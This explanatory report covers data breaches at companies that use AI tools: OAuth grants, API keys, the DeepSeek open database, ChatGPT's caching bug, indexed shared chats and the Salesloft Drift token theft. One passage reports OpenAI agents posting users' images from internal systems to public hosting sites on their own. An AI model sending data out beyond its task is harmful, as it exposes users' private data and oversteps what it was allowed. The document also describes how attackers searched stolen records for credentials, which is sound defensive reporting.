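# Data breaches in companies that use AI: leaked credentials, exposed chats and compromised vendors

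## How AI tools come to hold a company's data and credentials

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request, and most companies that use it rent it from outside vendors. When an employee types a question into a chatbot, the question goes to servers run by the chatbot's developer or by another firm that supplies the computing power. More capable tools also need access to the company's own systems, such as its email or source code, so the company gives them credentials (passwords, keys or tokens). As a result, AI vendors hold copies of their customers' data and often the credentials to retrieve more.

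Since 2023, outsiders have reached company data through databases left open to the internet, tokens stolen from vendors, malicious code in shared software, and AI assistants they could manipulate. Most of these techniques are older than the AI tools, but AI adoption seems to increase both the number of outside firms holding data or credentials worth stealing and the amount each firm holds.

### Breach, exposure and incident

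A data breach occurs when someone obtains protected data without permission. An exposure means that outsiders could have reached the data, whether or not anyone did. "Security incident" is the broadest term and covers both, along with events such as an attack that takes a website offline without stealing data.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the latest edition of the US telecoms company's annual study, defines a breach in much the same way. It counts any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information as an incident. A breach requires "confirmed disclosure" to an unauthorised party, not just potential exposure. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches.

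Legal definitions of a data breach vary. The *Personal data breaches* page from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, explains that EU law covers accidental loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised access. California's statute, reproduced by FindLaw, is narrower and covers "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data. For companies that file with the US securities regulator, the SEC, the federal rule in the eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* instead uses the term "cybersecurity incident", meaning an unauthorised occurrence that "jeopardizes" systems or the information in them. According to the accounting firm Forvis (2023), the SEC's view is that an accident can qualify even without confirmed malicious activity.

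Suppose a company leaves a folder of recorded customer calls open to the web for a week and keeps no log of who accessed it. By Verizon's definition, that is at most an incident. In California, the classification depends on whether somebody took a copy, which the company cannot prove either way. The SEC's definition could cover it without proof of theft. If an employee had instead accidentally deleted the only copy of the folder, it would still be a personal data breach in the EU, even though no outsider had heard the calls.

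The label for an event has legal consequences, so companies have reasons to choose it carefully. If EU law requires a company to report a breach, the company must notify the authority within 72 hours. A company that files with the SEC has four business days to report an incident after judging it material.

In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used on its website for developers. The dataset held limited identifying information about some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI described a "security incident" at Mixpanel that was "not a breach of OpenAI's systems", while SecurityBrief UK ran the headline *Data breach at OpenAI through analytics provider Mixpanel platform* (2025). Both accounts agree that the attacker took data about OpenAI's customers from a supplier's machines, which makes it a data breach.

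### One firm and four tools

Ostrand is a fictional company of 80 people that sells appointment software to dental clinics. It adopts four AI tools over about a year, and nobody there does anything unusual.

Staff paste draft contracts, a clinic's complaint, spreadsheet columns and code that will not run into the first tool, the chatbot. This data leaves Ostrand, and the vendor keeps it as conversation history for a period that depends on the subscription. The credential is an ordinary account. After login, the employee's browser also holds a session cookie, a small file that the website accepts in place of the password until the cookie expires. By Verizon's count, about two-thirds of AI users on company devices use personal accounts. When Ostrand's staff do this, the company cannot close the account or see what is in it.

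Then one account manager connects a meeting assistant to her work email and calendar. It joins and records calls, writes summaries and drafts follow-up messages. The audio, transcripts, guest lists and part of her mailbox go to the vendor, which stores them on servers it probably rents from a large cloud company. Much of this material belongs to other people, including the clinics on those calls, which didn't choose the assistant. Some of them may not know where the recordings went. The new credential is an OAuth token, which lets the vendor act on her account without knowing her password. The vendor keeps the token on its own server, where Ostrand can't see it.

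The developers start using a coding agent, a program that reads a body of source code, edits files and runs commands until a task is finished. The agent sends source files and the output of its commands outside the firm. If it opens a settings file to find out why a database will not connect, it can send the database password too. A saved record of the session, called an agent trace, may stay on the developer's laptop, at the vendor, or both. The agent needs a key or login token to reach its model, and usually a second token to propose changes on the service where Ostrand keeps its code.

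Last, Ostrand adds an AI feature to its own product that summarizes patients' messages for the receptionist. It pays an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for other companies and returns the answers. The feature sends patients' messages to the provider all day, without any employee deciding to send them. What the provider keeps depends on the contract and on how the provider configures its logs. The credential is an API key, a string of characters that gives Ostrand's software access to the provider's service and identifies the account to bill. Ostrand keeps the key in an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program's code.

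So Ostrand now relies on four vendors, and its credentials are stored in browsers, on laptops, and on its own and other companies' servers. The meeting assistant's token is the least familiar of these credentials and needs the most explanation.

### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth is a standard way for a user to let one company's app into an account at another company. Without it, the meeting assistant would have to ask for the account manager's email password and keep a copy, which is the arrangement OAuth exists to avoid. Google sets out its own version in its developer documentation. Applied to the meeting assistant, which runs on a server, it goes like this:

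1. The vendor registers its app with Google in advance and receives a client ID, which names the app, and a client secret, which works as the app's own password.
2. The account manager presses "connect". Her browser goes to a Google page, and the address carries a list of the permissions the vendor wants. These permissions are the scopes.
3. Google checks who she is. She enters her password there and, if Ostrand requires one, a second factor such as a code from her phone. The vendor sees neither.
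4. Google shows a consent screen listing the scopes, and she agrees.
5. Google sends her browser back to the vendor with a short authorisation code. The vendor's server exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token.
6. The server attaches the access token to each request, say to read tomorrow's calendar. Google answers if the token is valid and its scopes cover the request.
7. The access token expires, usually after an hour. The server then presents the refresh token and receives a new access token.

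Step 7 repeats for as long as the refresh token is valid, without her involvement. Microsoft's consent page describes this as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Microsoft's refresh tokens typically last 90 days, but each use produces a new one, so an app in regular use can stay connected more or less indefinitely. Google's refresh tokens can also work for years. The email-software company Nylas, restating Google's rules, says that six months without use is one of the things that end a token.

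The scopes a user grants determine what an app's token can reach. A token for Google Calendar does not open the same user's contacts, but other scopes are very wide. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026), a post for the security company Averlon, describes what several of Google's scopes permit. The full Drive scope allows an app to read, change and delete every file the user can see, including files that colleagues have shared. The full Gmail scope allows it to read, send and delete mail, and to set filters that quietly forward or hide it. So the account manager's single click could have given the app access to many documents that other people at Ostrand wrote.

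Google advises developers to request scopes one at a time, when a feature needs them. For example, an app that can save events to a calendar should wait to request that access until the user presses the button to save one. This advice is hard to follow for AI agents because, as Arcade (2026) argues, an agent's maker often does not know in advance which tools a user will need, and so requests access to everything that might come up. The agent also works while the user is away, so the maker has to keep refresh tokens on its servers. Arcade sells a competing way of handling such tokens and has an interest in criticizing the usual one, but both points follow from what agents are meant to do. Arcade also concedes that the weakness is old, citing token and key thefts at the software-building services Travis CI and CircleCI in 2022 and 2023.

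A vendor with ten thousand users may hold ten thousand refresh tokens in one cloud account. An intruder who gets into that account does not need to attack each user separately.

### Why a stolen token needs no password

The password and second factor are checked in step 3, but by step 6 Google checks only the token. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work like a cinema ticket with no name on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use just as any other holder can, without proving possession of anything else.

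According to MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, access through a token "negates the effectiveness of a second authentication factor". It may also survive a password change, and it is hard to spot because the requests resemble the ones the app makes every day. A thief who uses a token to read someone's email can also get into other accounts by requesting password resets from any service that sends its reset links to that mailbox.

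Whether changing a password shuts out an intruder who holds an app's token depends on the company that issued the token and on the kind of app. Microsoft's published table shows that if an app runs on a server and keeps its own secret, as the meeting assistant does, its refresh token stays valid when the user changes her password. The token also stays valid when an administrator resets the password through one of Microsoft's consoles, but is revoked when the administrator uses either of two others. Revoking the tokens directly works in every case. Google, by contrast, cancels the tokens of apps that use mail scopes when the password changes, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, though there are exceptions, including scripts built on Google's own Apps Script.

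A thief sometimes needs more than the token, however. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the internet standards body's current advice, describes refresh tokens as an attractive target because they carry the full access the user granted. It also notes that the standard ties a server app's refresh token to that app. A thief who steals only the refresh token should fail at step 7, because Google or Microsoft will also expect the app's secret. A stolen access token works without the secret but expires within about an hour. This protection is weaker when the vendor keeps the tokens and the app's secret in the same cloud account, because one intrusion can then expose both.

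Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend a stronger design, sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a party that can also prove it holds a certain cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless by itself. For apps that cannot store a secret securely, such as those on a phone, they also accept rotation, in which each refresh produces a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief and the app both hold a copy, one of them will sooner or later present a cancelled token, and the server then revokes the live one. The server cannot tell which of them was the thief, so the legitimate user has to log in and consent again. Microsoft's system also issues a new refresh token at each use, but it does not cancel the old one, so it cannot detect a stolen token this way.

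An attacker can persuade someone to issue a token instead of stealing one. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes callers who pose as IT support and talk employees through approving a malicious app in Salesforce, a system where companies keep customer records. The employee logs in normally and passes the second factor, and approving the app on the consent screen then gives it a token. The FBI warns that such an app bypasses many traditional defences, including password resets, and that its activity can look like that of a trusted integration.

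### API keys, environment variables and infostealers

As with a bearer token, anyone who holds an API key can usually use it. A developer creates the key on the provider's website, without going through a consent screen, and copies it into the software that needs it. The key commonly works until someone deletes it. Its limits depend on the provider, and some keys give access to everything in the account. Ostrand's key for the inference provider would let a thief use AI models at Ostrand's expense. This access alone is enough to support a trade in stolen access known as LLMjacking. Depending on the provider, the key may also give access to stored prompts and answers.

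| | OAuth grant for the meeting assistant | API key for the inference provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | An employee, on a consent screen | A developer, on the provider's website |
| Whose access it carries | That employee's, within the scopes | The company's account |
| Who holds the secret | The assistant's vendor | Ostrand |
| How long it lasts | About an hour for the access token, months or longer for the refresh token | Commonly until someone deletes it |
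| What a thief gains | Mail, calendar or files | Paid model use, and sometimes stored data |

Developers store credentials in environment variables, which a program reads when it starts. This keeps the keys out of the source code, which many people copy and which sometimes becomes public by accident. But malicious code running inside the program can usually read the variables too, and so can anyone who takes over the hosting account where they are set. Vercel (2026), a hosting company, reported that an intruder had decrypted customers' environment variables after a compromise that began at an AI tool one employee used.

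Credentials on laptops face a different threat, malware called an infostealer, which copies saved passwords, cookies and tokens from a computer and sends them to the attacker. Victims typically install it unknowingly with a pirated program or a fake update, and it can finish in minutes. A stolen session cookie, like a stolen token, lets the attacker skip the login and second factor because the user has already completed them. Ostrand's developers have made their laptops more valuable targets by keeping the coding agent's key in a settings file and perhaps leaving a database password in an old agent trace. An infostealer on a vendor's computer can also expose Ostrand. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the Vercel intrusion to an infostealer called Lumma Stealer on the AI vendor's side, about two months before anyone disclosed the intrusion.

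### The arithmetic of many vendors

Each vendor may be fairly safe taken singly. Suppose that each has a chance p of a breach in a given year, and that the vendors' fortunes are independent, so that a breach at one makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. One vendor gets through the year unharmed with probability 1 − p. All n of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is what remains:

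1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a figure chosen for illustration and not measured, the chance is about 10% with five vendors. It rises to about 29% if Ostrand's departments keep choosing tools until there are seventeen vendors, and it passes 50% at thirty-five.

The assumption that vendors' breaches are independent is weak, because AI vendors rent from the same few cloud companies and build on the same free software, and many of them pass their customers' prompts to the same model providers. Suppose half of each vendor's 2% chance of a breach comes from one supplier that all of them use. That supplier then has a 1% chance of a breach, and any such breach reaches every vendor.

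| Vendors | At least one breach, all independent | At least one breach, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 17 | 29% | 17% |
| 35 | 51% | 31% |

The average number of breached vendors per year is the same in both columns. Compared with seventeen independent vendors, sharing a supplier makes a year with any breach less likely, but it raises the chance that all seventeen are breached in the same year from nearly zero to 1%. Ostrand would then have to replace every key and token at once.

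The chance of a breach, p, differs between real vendors, and a breach at one may not expose Ostrand's data. Verizon found that only 23% of the third-party organisations it examined had fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor login on their cloud accounts, which gives some idea of how much suppliers' security varies. It also found that 48% of all breaches involved a third party, up 60% from the year before. The 48% is a share of past breaches, so it can't be used as p, the chance that a given vendor is breached.

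Ostrand would also have trouble counting n because its supplier list names four AI vendors but none of the companies those vendors depend on. An OpenAI customer making such a list in October 2025 would have had little reason to include Mixpanel, one of OpenAI's vendors.

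## DeepSeek's open database and other leaks of chat and training data

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a database open to the internet without a password. By 27 January, its chatbot app had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. Two days later, the cloud security company Wiz announced that it had found more than a million lines of DeepSeek's internal logs in the database, including users' chats.

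### How Wiz found the database

Wiz began with DeepSeek's public domain names and found about 30 subdomains reachable from the internet. Most of them, such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation, looked harmless. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but a server can run other services on other ports. The researchers checked those too and found 8123 and 9000 open. Both led to a database running on ClickHouse, free software that many companies use to store and search logs.

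ClickHouse includes a web page where visitors can type commands to the database. The researchers opened it and listed the tables. One table, called log_stream, held more than a million entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. They contained chat history, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services, all in plain text. Nir Ohfeld, Wiz's head of vulnerability research, said that finding this kind of exposure usually takes hours of scanning, but that this one was "at the front door", according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* (2025).

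The database accepted any command, so a visitor had full control of it. Wiz also thought that, depending on DeepSeek's settings, a visitor could have used the database to fetch passwords and files from its server. Wiz did not try this, and says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing the database's contents. This deeper access is therefore a plausible inference, though the exposure of chats and keys is well established.

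The figure of a million refers to log entries, and a single message can produce several entries as it passes through a company's systems. Wiz didn't report how many users or conversations were involved. The length of the exposure is also unknown, because the date of the earliest entry doesn't show when the database became reachable.

Wiz had no contact at DeepSeek and sent its findings to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Closing it would not have cancelled any API keys that someone had already copied.

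Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak believed that someone else had found the database before Wiz did, because it was so easy to find, Satter (2025) reported for Reuters in *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*. Engadget reported that there was no evidence of this. The two accounts are compatible, since the evidence would be in DeepSeek's own access records, if it kept any, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. The event is best described as an exposure in which Wiz is the only party known to have accessed the database.

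A similar case came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, a platform that offers many companies' AI models in one place. The news site Cybernews found a storage folder of 17.6 million files open to the internet. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files included business documents. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that they included more than 144,000 chat logs and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access.

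Ohfeld counted open databases like DeepSeek's among "the same old vulnerabilities". The contents of these databases are newer, as is the speed at which a popular chatbot can fill one.

### Samsung's source code in ChatGPT

In April 2023, Samsung found three cases in which engineers in its semiconductor division had put confidential material, including source code and meeting minutes, into ChatGPT, according to Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that one engineer wanted ChatGPT to check code for errors. The leak involved no break-in, and it is unclear whether any other ChatGPT user saw the material.

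In a memo to staff that Bloomberg reviewed, Samsung said it feared that it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers, and that the data might reach other users (The Japan Times, 2023). The fear about other users had some basis, because ChatGPT at the time used conversations for training by default, and a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data. Samsung's loss of control over its code was more certain, because the code was on OpenAI's servers whether or not a model was trained on it.

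Samsung's consumer-device division temporarily banned generative AI on company computers, tablets and phones from 1 May 2023. It also told staff not to enter company information into these tools on their own devices, and warned that they could lose their jobs for breaking these rules. Jo also reports that Samsung was developing an in-house tool for translation, summaries and code, and that OpenAI had just added a mode that let users keep their chats out of training.

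Samsung has since reversed the policy. In June 2026 the same division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its employees after a trial with roughly 2,500 of them, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) says the deployment also covers all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea. Engineers now have the company's approval to ask ChatGPT to check their code, which still goes to an outside vendor but under a business contract that gives Samsung control over accounts and access.

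### The ChatGPT caching bug

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT showed some users other people's data. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, a free software library that linked ChatGPT's servers to a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. The failure worked like this:

1. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. A server sent a request down a connection, collected the answer and returned the connection to the pool.
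2. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed behind in the connection.
3. The next request to use that connection, often for a different user, received the leftover answer.
4. Usually the leftover was the wrong type of data and produced an error. Occasionally the type matched, and ChatGPT displayed another user's information as if it were correct.

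At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw titles from a stranger's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

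OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data reached someone else was extremely low, since another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page at the wrong moment. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a fix and notified the affected users. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it, which would have contained the bug even with the faulty library.

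Within two weeks, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing the leak and broader objections to how the company trained its models and checked users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. In July 2023 South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (under $3,000) for failing to report the leak in time. The regulator counted 687 affected users in the country.

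The Garante imposed a far larger fine of €15 million in December 2024. It covered OpenAI's failure to notify the authority of the leak, as well as the objections about training and age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The small Korean fine seems to be the only remaining penalty for the bug.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte storage link

Microsoft's AI researchers gave the public access to many more files than they meant to publish. Their page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave readers a link to Microsoft's cloud storage for downloading image-recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a kind of bearer token. Whoever creates a SAS token chooses which files it gives access to, what visitors can do with them and when it expires.

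Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that this token opened the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The token also allowed visitors to delete and overwrite files. An attacker could have carried out a supply-chain attack by replacing the public models with versions that ran malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Wiz does not report that anyone did so.

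The researchers posted the link in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody renewed it until 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the link's token two days later. Microsoft (2023) says that the exposure involved no customer data. It also admits that its own scanner had already detected the link, but the company had mistaken the finding for a false alarm. Microsoft fixed that process and extended its scanning of public code to catch any SAS token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

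The two companies disagree about the cause. Microsoft says SAS tokens have no vulnerability but, like other secrets, need careful handling. It advises letting them expire within an hour. Wiz thinks the type of token used here is too hard to manage safely. Creating one leaves no record for an administrator to find, and the storage account still looks private. Cancelling one means replacing the key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key.

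Wiz sells software that finds such tokens, so it has an interest in this argument, but the case mostly supports it. A careful employee would have avoided the mistake. Once it was made, Microsoft's main chance of noticing it was a scanner alert, which the company dismissed. If Microsoft had kept the public models in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends, even a badly configured token would not have exposed the private files.

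### Shared conversations in search results

Most chatbots have a share button, which copies a conversation to a separate web page. The page has no login, and a search engine that finds the address can list it unless the site blocks indexing. Users still tend to treat the address as private because they send it to only one or two people.

In 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT users choose to make a shared chat discoverable by search engines. The option came with a disclaimer, but many people seem to have misunderstood it. Willison (2025) describes a "material volume" of users who had made private chats searchable by accident. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear". The company then removed the option, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it had created too many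 chances for people to share things by accident. OpenAI also began working with search engines to remove chats already listed.

CPO Magazine gives 4,500 chats as an initial count, but the total was almost 100,000, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of its Grok chatbot less warning. The share button published each link on Grok's website without a disclaimer and left it open to search engines. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that more than 370,000 chats ended up in search results. They included medical questions, business details and at least one password. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment, and her article mentions no change to the feature.

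The problem returned in July 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Reddit users discovered that a particular Google search listed many shared Claude conversations, some reportedly containing names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic told Nolan that it does not give search engines lists of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links. Its explanation implies that search engines could find the links after users posted or passed them on. The search soon stopped working, but many of the pages remained open to anyone who already had the link.

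Another flaw let an attacker build a public ChatGPT conversation that ran hidden code in the logged-in session of anyone who opened its shared link and sent that person's private chats to an outside server. Researchers at Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October 2026 and OpenAI fixed it by 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts.

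### Accidental publications by AI developers in 2026

Leading AI developers have also published internal material by mistake. Anthropic did so twice in one week of March 2026. The first time, the system that managed its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do so for some files. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outsiders could reach nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were discarded images, but others described an unreleased model and a private event for chief executives. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic closed access after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, contacted the company. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system and said that no customer data was involved.

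Days later Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, with a source map that should not have been in the package. Developers usually compress a program before publishing it, and a source map is a debugging file that links the compressed version to the readable original. On 31 March a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that the file exposed Claude Code's full source code. InfoQ (2026) reports that people had copied all of it to GitHub within hours, so withdrawing the release could not undo the leak.

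*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code. The code was from the software around the model, which gives it instructions for using tools and limits its behaviour. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, did not leak. Anthropic said the release contained no sensitive customer data or credentials and called it a packaging mistake, "not a security breach". That seems fair as far as customers are concerned, but competitors could study the product, and attackers could look for weaknesses in a program that runs commands on developers' computers. Anthropic had already had a chance to learn from this mistake, because an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

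In April 2026 OpenAI reported a security issue with Axios, an outside developer tool, and took steps to protect the process that certifies its Mac apps as genuine. *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had taken images from its internal training and testing systems and posted them to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 instances, all involving images that people had put into ChatGPT. The links were unlisted, and the hosting companies had taken down most of the images by the time of the disclosure. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether 53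 is the number of images or of users, and that OpenAI had not said what the images showed.

This case has less precedent than the others because software that was supposed to be working on a task sent the data out on its own. At DeepSeek, Microsoft and Anthropic, people left something open or published the wrong file.

### Why chat records reveal so much

Unlike a search query, which is usually a few words long, a chat often includes the reason for the question, the document it concerns and several rounds of follow-up. Nolan notes that people use chatbots to think out loud about work, health and legal problems, which makes a shared chat more sensitive than a typical shared document. Removing the account name may not protect users much, since they often identify themselves in what they write.

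One chat can also combine information that a company would normally keep in separate systems. An Ostrand developer who asks why a program fails might paste in the code, an error message containing a clinic's name and a settings file with a live password. A thief who read that chat would learn the password and what it opens.

### How long a chat exists

A leak can only expose records that still exist. Suppose someone at Ostrand pastes a clinic's complaint into a personal ChatGPT account and deletes the chat the same afternoon. The chat disappears from the screen at once, but under its standard policy OpenAI can take up to 30 days to remove it from its systems, with exceptions for security and legal duties. If the employee never deletes the chat, it stays in the account's history indefinitely.

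Allowing a company to train on data can create another copy that is kept longer. The images that OpenAI's agents posted came from users whose settings allowed training. According to The Brussels Times, these users had agreed to this, while Mills says they had not opted out. Mills's wording is more informative because it would include people who never opened the settings menu. OpenAI had passed the images through a filter meant to break the link to their owners, but the images themselves remained. OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default, so the same complaint pasted into a company account would normally have stayed out of the training data.

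In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. For users who refused, it kept its existing 30-day period for deleted chats. Allowing training can therefore add years to the time in which a breach could expose a conversation.

A court can override these settings. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted, but not ChatGPT Enterprise chats or those of customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

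The employee's deleted complaint could have been among them, and Ostrand would have had no way to find out. Vendors' suppliers may hold further copies. Notion's customers learned this in November 2026, when a breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some Notion AI chats (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*).

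## The Salesloft Drift breach: tokens stolen from a sales chatbot

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find potential customers. In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift to copy records from hundreds of those companies, without breaking into any of them separately.

Drift is a chatbot owned by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. According to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025), it turns conversations with customers into sales leads in Salesforce, the customer-records system. To do this, Drift needed an OAuth token for the Salesforce account of each company that used it. Drift kept these tokens in its own cloud account, as the meeting assistant's vendor does with Ostrand's tokens.

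### How the attacker reached the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company (now under a joint name) posts its security notices, gives this sequence:

1. From March to June 2025 the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, which held its source code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically.
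2. During the same months, the attacker explored the Salesloft and Drift systems.
3. The attacker then entered Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, and took customers' OAuth tokens.
4. With these tokens, the attacker requested data from the customers' other systems, as Drift itself would.

Mandiant's final summary dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, about four and a half months before the first known use of a stolen token. The attacker used Salesloft's personal access tokens, which let a program act on GitHub without a password, to look for stored secrets. The attacker also copied environment variables.

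CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not said how the attacker got into its GitHub account. Mandiant did not explain this in its final summary, or how the attacker got from GitHub to AWS. The attacker may have used a cloud credential left in the code or in an environment variable. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Salesloft later replacing secrets found in its code.

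### Ten days of theft and a late revocation

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. It calls the attacker UNC6395, one of the two groups in the FBI's alert about Salesforce. On 20 August, two days after the last known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce closed the route by revoking all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

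Salesloft at first told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as compromised. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that the email connection had exposed one of its mailboxes.

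Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens itself by replacing the keys that identified its app, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke that key themselves in the other service. Salesloft took all of Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, although some of its connections took longer to restore.

The usual count of victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Larsen and colleagues give no number in their report. Google's figure could be too high, because a company could have had a token in Drift without losing any data, or too low, because Google could count only the organisations it knew about. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) puts the number in the hundreds, which is probably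 as precise as the public evidence allows. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that was among the victims, lost mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic support data.

### The search for more credentials

Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted credentials, though business contacts also have some value to criminals. The attacker first counted four kinds of Salesforce record: customer accounts, possible sales, users and "cases", which are mostly support requests. The attacker then ran queries for the records themselves, including one for up to 10,000 cases at a time.

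The attacker then searched the copied text for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data. Such a search takes little skill: the identifiers of long-term AWS keys, for example, begin with AKIA, so an ordinary text search will find them. A query published by Clari/Salesloft shows that the attacker also searched for known patterns inside Salesforce. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained.

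Google advised victims to search their own records for credentials, much as the thief had, before the thief could use them. Its suggested search terms included AKIA, "password", "secret" and the addresses of company login pages. It also recommended TruffleHog, a free program that finds credentials in text and can test whether they still work.

The attacker seems to have had the same program. One of the victims was Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their delivery. Cloudflare (2025) found that on 9 August someone using TruffleHog had tested a Cloudflare customer's API token, which was invalid. The attacker did not enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account until three days later, so the token must have come from somewhere else. Cloudflare thinks it may have come from another Drift customer, in which case the attacker was already trying stolen credentials a day after the first known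 thefts.

### The 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases

Cloudflare had put Drift on its website so that visitors could contact the company. It also used Salesforce to handle support requests, and Drift's credential could read them. Its investigators reconstructed what the attacker did there:

| August 2025 (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in and listed every type of record |
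| 13th, 19:33 | Examined how cases were laid out and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled cases, and checked the limits on data requests |
| 16th, 19:26 | Returned after more than two days and counted the cases |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Logged in from a new address and copied the text of the cases |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the copying job |

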